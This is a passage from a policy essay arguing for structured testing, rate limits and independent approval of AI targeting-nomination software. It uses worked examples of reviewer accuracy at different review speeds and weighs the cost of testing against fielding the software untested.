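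Suppose a force plans to process 600 nominations a day with nine reviewers, who each review for seven hours at about ten nominations an hour. Before the trial, it writes down two requirements: at least 70 percent of the model's nominations must be correct, and reviewers must reject at least 80 percent of the false ones. In the trial, 480 of the model's 600 nominations (80 percent) are correct, so the model meets the first requirement. The reviewers meet the second when they review four nominations an hour, but not at the planned rate of ten.

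| Type of target | Nominations a day | False nominations | Rejected at 4 an hour | Rejected at 10 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radar sites | 200 | 20 | 90% | 90% |
| Vehicles | 400 | 100 | 84% | 42% |
| All | 600 | 120 | 85% | 50% |

An official would approve the plan after seeing only the model's score, but might limit all reviews to four an hour after seeing only the bottom row. The separate rows show that radar sites don't need the limit, since reviewers catch the same share of errors there at both speeds. The next table compares the options, assuming that reviewers accept 95 percent of correct nominations at either speed.

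| Decision | Nominations reviewed a day | Correct ones approved | False ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve as planned | 600 | 456 | 60 |
| Limit everything to 4 an hour | 252 | 192 | 8 |
| Limit only vehicles to 4 an hour | 372 | 294 | 9 |
| Limit only vehicles, with 18 reviewers | 600 | 456 | 18 |

The third option approves about 100 more real targets a day than the second, and only one more false target. The fourth matches the original plan's output with less than a third of its errors, but it requires nine more reviewers. The official should still ask for a short trial of the mixed arrangement, because reviewers who hurry through radar sites all morning may not slow down for vehicles in the afternoon. The trial also needs enough independent cases to show that 84 percent is reliably above 80.

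Limits on location follow the same reasoning, so a trial on desert imagery supports approval only for deserts. The platform should enforce every limit itself, because users will probably stop following a limit that exists only in a memo once they get busy.

Retesting makes sense when evaluators know why the system failed and someone can fix it. For example, if reviewers approved false vehicles because the screen hid the age of the newest image, developers can move the image date to the top of the screen and evaluators can repeat the trial with new cases.

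Refusing to use the system is right when no workable review rate meets the requirement. If reviewers rejected only 60 percent of false vehicle identifications even with unlimited time, slowing them down would not help, because the files don't contain the information they need. The force could still use the software for radar sites.

The person who signs the approval should come from outside the command that sets the strike rate. The procedure for autonomous weapons is a workable model. Named senior officials approve a system and review it again after major changes. For targeting software, each approval should cover one version, one theatre, and a list of target types with a maximum rate for each, and it should expire on a set date.

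### Does testing cost lives?

The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption while rivals pressed ahead. Delay can also lead to civilian deaths if the new system would have prevented mistakes.

A rough calculation shows when this objection is right. Suppose a force approves 100 targets a day, ten of them wrongly. It thinks new software has an 80 percent chance of cutting the wrong approvals to five a day and a 20 percent chance of raising them to 20. If the force uses the software at once, it avoids two wrong approvals a day on average. If it tests the software for 30 days and then uses it only if it reduces wrong approvals, it avoids none during the test and four a day on average afterwards.

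| Wrong approvals avoided on average | 38-day war | 300-day war |
|---|---|---|
| Use the software at once | 76 | 600 |
| Test during the first 30 days | 32 | 1,080 |
| Test before the war | 152 | 1,200 |

So in a war shorter than 60 days, a force that starts without a tested system does better on average by using it untested than by testing it first. The first phase of the war with Iran lasted 38 days. But testing before the war is better than either option, however long the war lasts, and a military that spends years preparing its target lists has time for a 30-day test. If the chance that the software works is below two-thirds, using it untested makes things worse on average, however short the war. The calculation assumes that the test always gives the right answer and that a force that skips it never notices a bad system, so real differences would be smaller.

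Adopting a system quickly doesn't always bring military advantage either. Gallego warns that the United States could lose access to bases and airspace after an incident involving friendly or allied casualties, and that enemies might deliberately trigger such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded system.

A force can allow time-limited exceptions for real emergencies. The memorandum already does this for contractors who break its policies. Agencies may keep working with them for up to a year where national security requires it, but must report each exception in writing within 30 days. An exception for untested targeting software could work the same way, with a much shorter limit and a low maximum rate.

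### Can anyone simulate a war?

Nobody can fully simulate a conflict. Human Rights Watch, which wants more testing, concedes that trials give only a partial picture of how an AI system fails, and that data from one conflict may not apply well to another. It concludes that forces should not use such systems until they understand them. A defender of rapid fielding could argue instead that forces learn most by using a system and correcting it.

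The objection weakens a passing result much more than a failing one. Reviewers who miss half of the false vehicles in a heated room, with working data links and nobody shooting at them, are unlikely to do better in a war. If reviewers catch 84 percent in the test, they may catch fewer under fire, which is a reason to limit the system's use and monitor it after fielding.

Callahan proposes asking whether a force can prove that a specific system does its task lawfully in a specific context. This is a more modest question than whether an AI system is trustworthy in general. His example is a convoy of identical pickup trucks, a model that both civilians and fighters drive. Evaluators could build thousands of ambiguous cases like this one without claiming that the tests reproduce a war.

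Correcting a system through use is valuable once it has passed a trial. Before that, it means learning from errors that harm the people the system wrongly nominates as targets, who can't report the fault.

### Do the results have to stay secret?

Some test results need to be kept secret. An enemy who learned that a model fails in snow would move in snow. Even the maximum review rate could help an enemy, who might set out enough decoys to overwhelm the reviewers.

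A force could publish much of the rest at little risk, including how it tests, who ran the trial, how many reviewers and seeded errors the trial included, whether the system met its requirements, and whether the approval has limits. These details wouldn't help anyone hide a launcher. The public now gets much less, even about weapons that the main directive, Directive 3000.09, clearly covers. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies that directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

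A force can keep the results from the public and still share them with some outsiders. Test officials, inspectors and members of the relevant congressional committees can have clearance to read the full results, and the force could clear a few academic researchers to rerun the analysis. If it withholds the results from all of these people too, the secrecy protects the program from criticism as much as from the enemy.

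### Who should have to prove what

Shoker and Dorsey put the burden of proof on states before deployment and want companies to supply the information that states need to meet it. The alternative is to let forces use a system until someone shows that it causes harm. Showing this is nearly impossible for targeting software, because the evidence is in classified logs. Years after Maven reached Somalia, researchers could only compare death counts from before and after its arrival. It seems fairer to put the burden on the party that holds the records.

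A trial that includes unassisted teams tests the old method as well as the new tool. This addresses the best argument against requiring such proof, which is that nobody ever required it of older methods, and that requiring it only of new tools could keep a worse method in use.

Shoker and Dorsey add that better technology can raise the legal standard. If software makes it feasible to check every site against a new image, for example, a force has less excuse for skipping that precaution. An army that advertises what its system can do may have to show that it used those abilities to protect civilians as well as to find targets.

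A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". If so, the operator who answers for an attack should be able to see how often people in the same job, working at the same speed, approved something they should have rejected. Until the force has measured this, it should keep to the last system version and working speed that passed testing.
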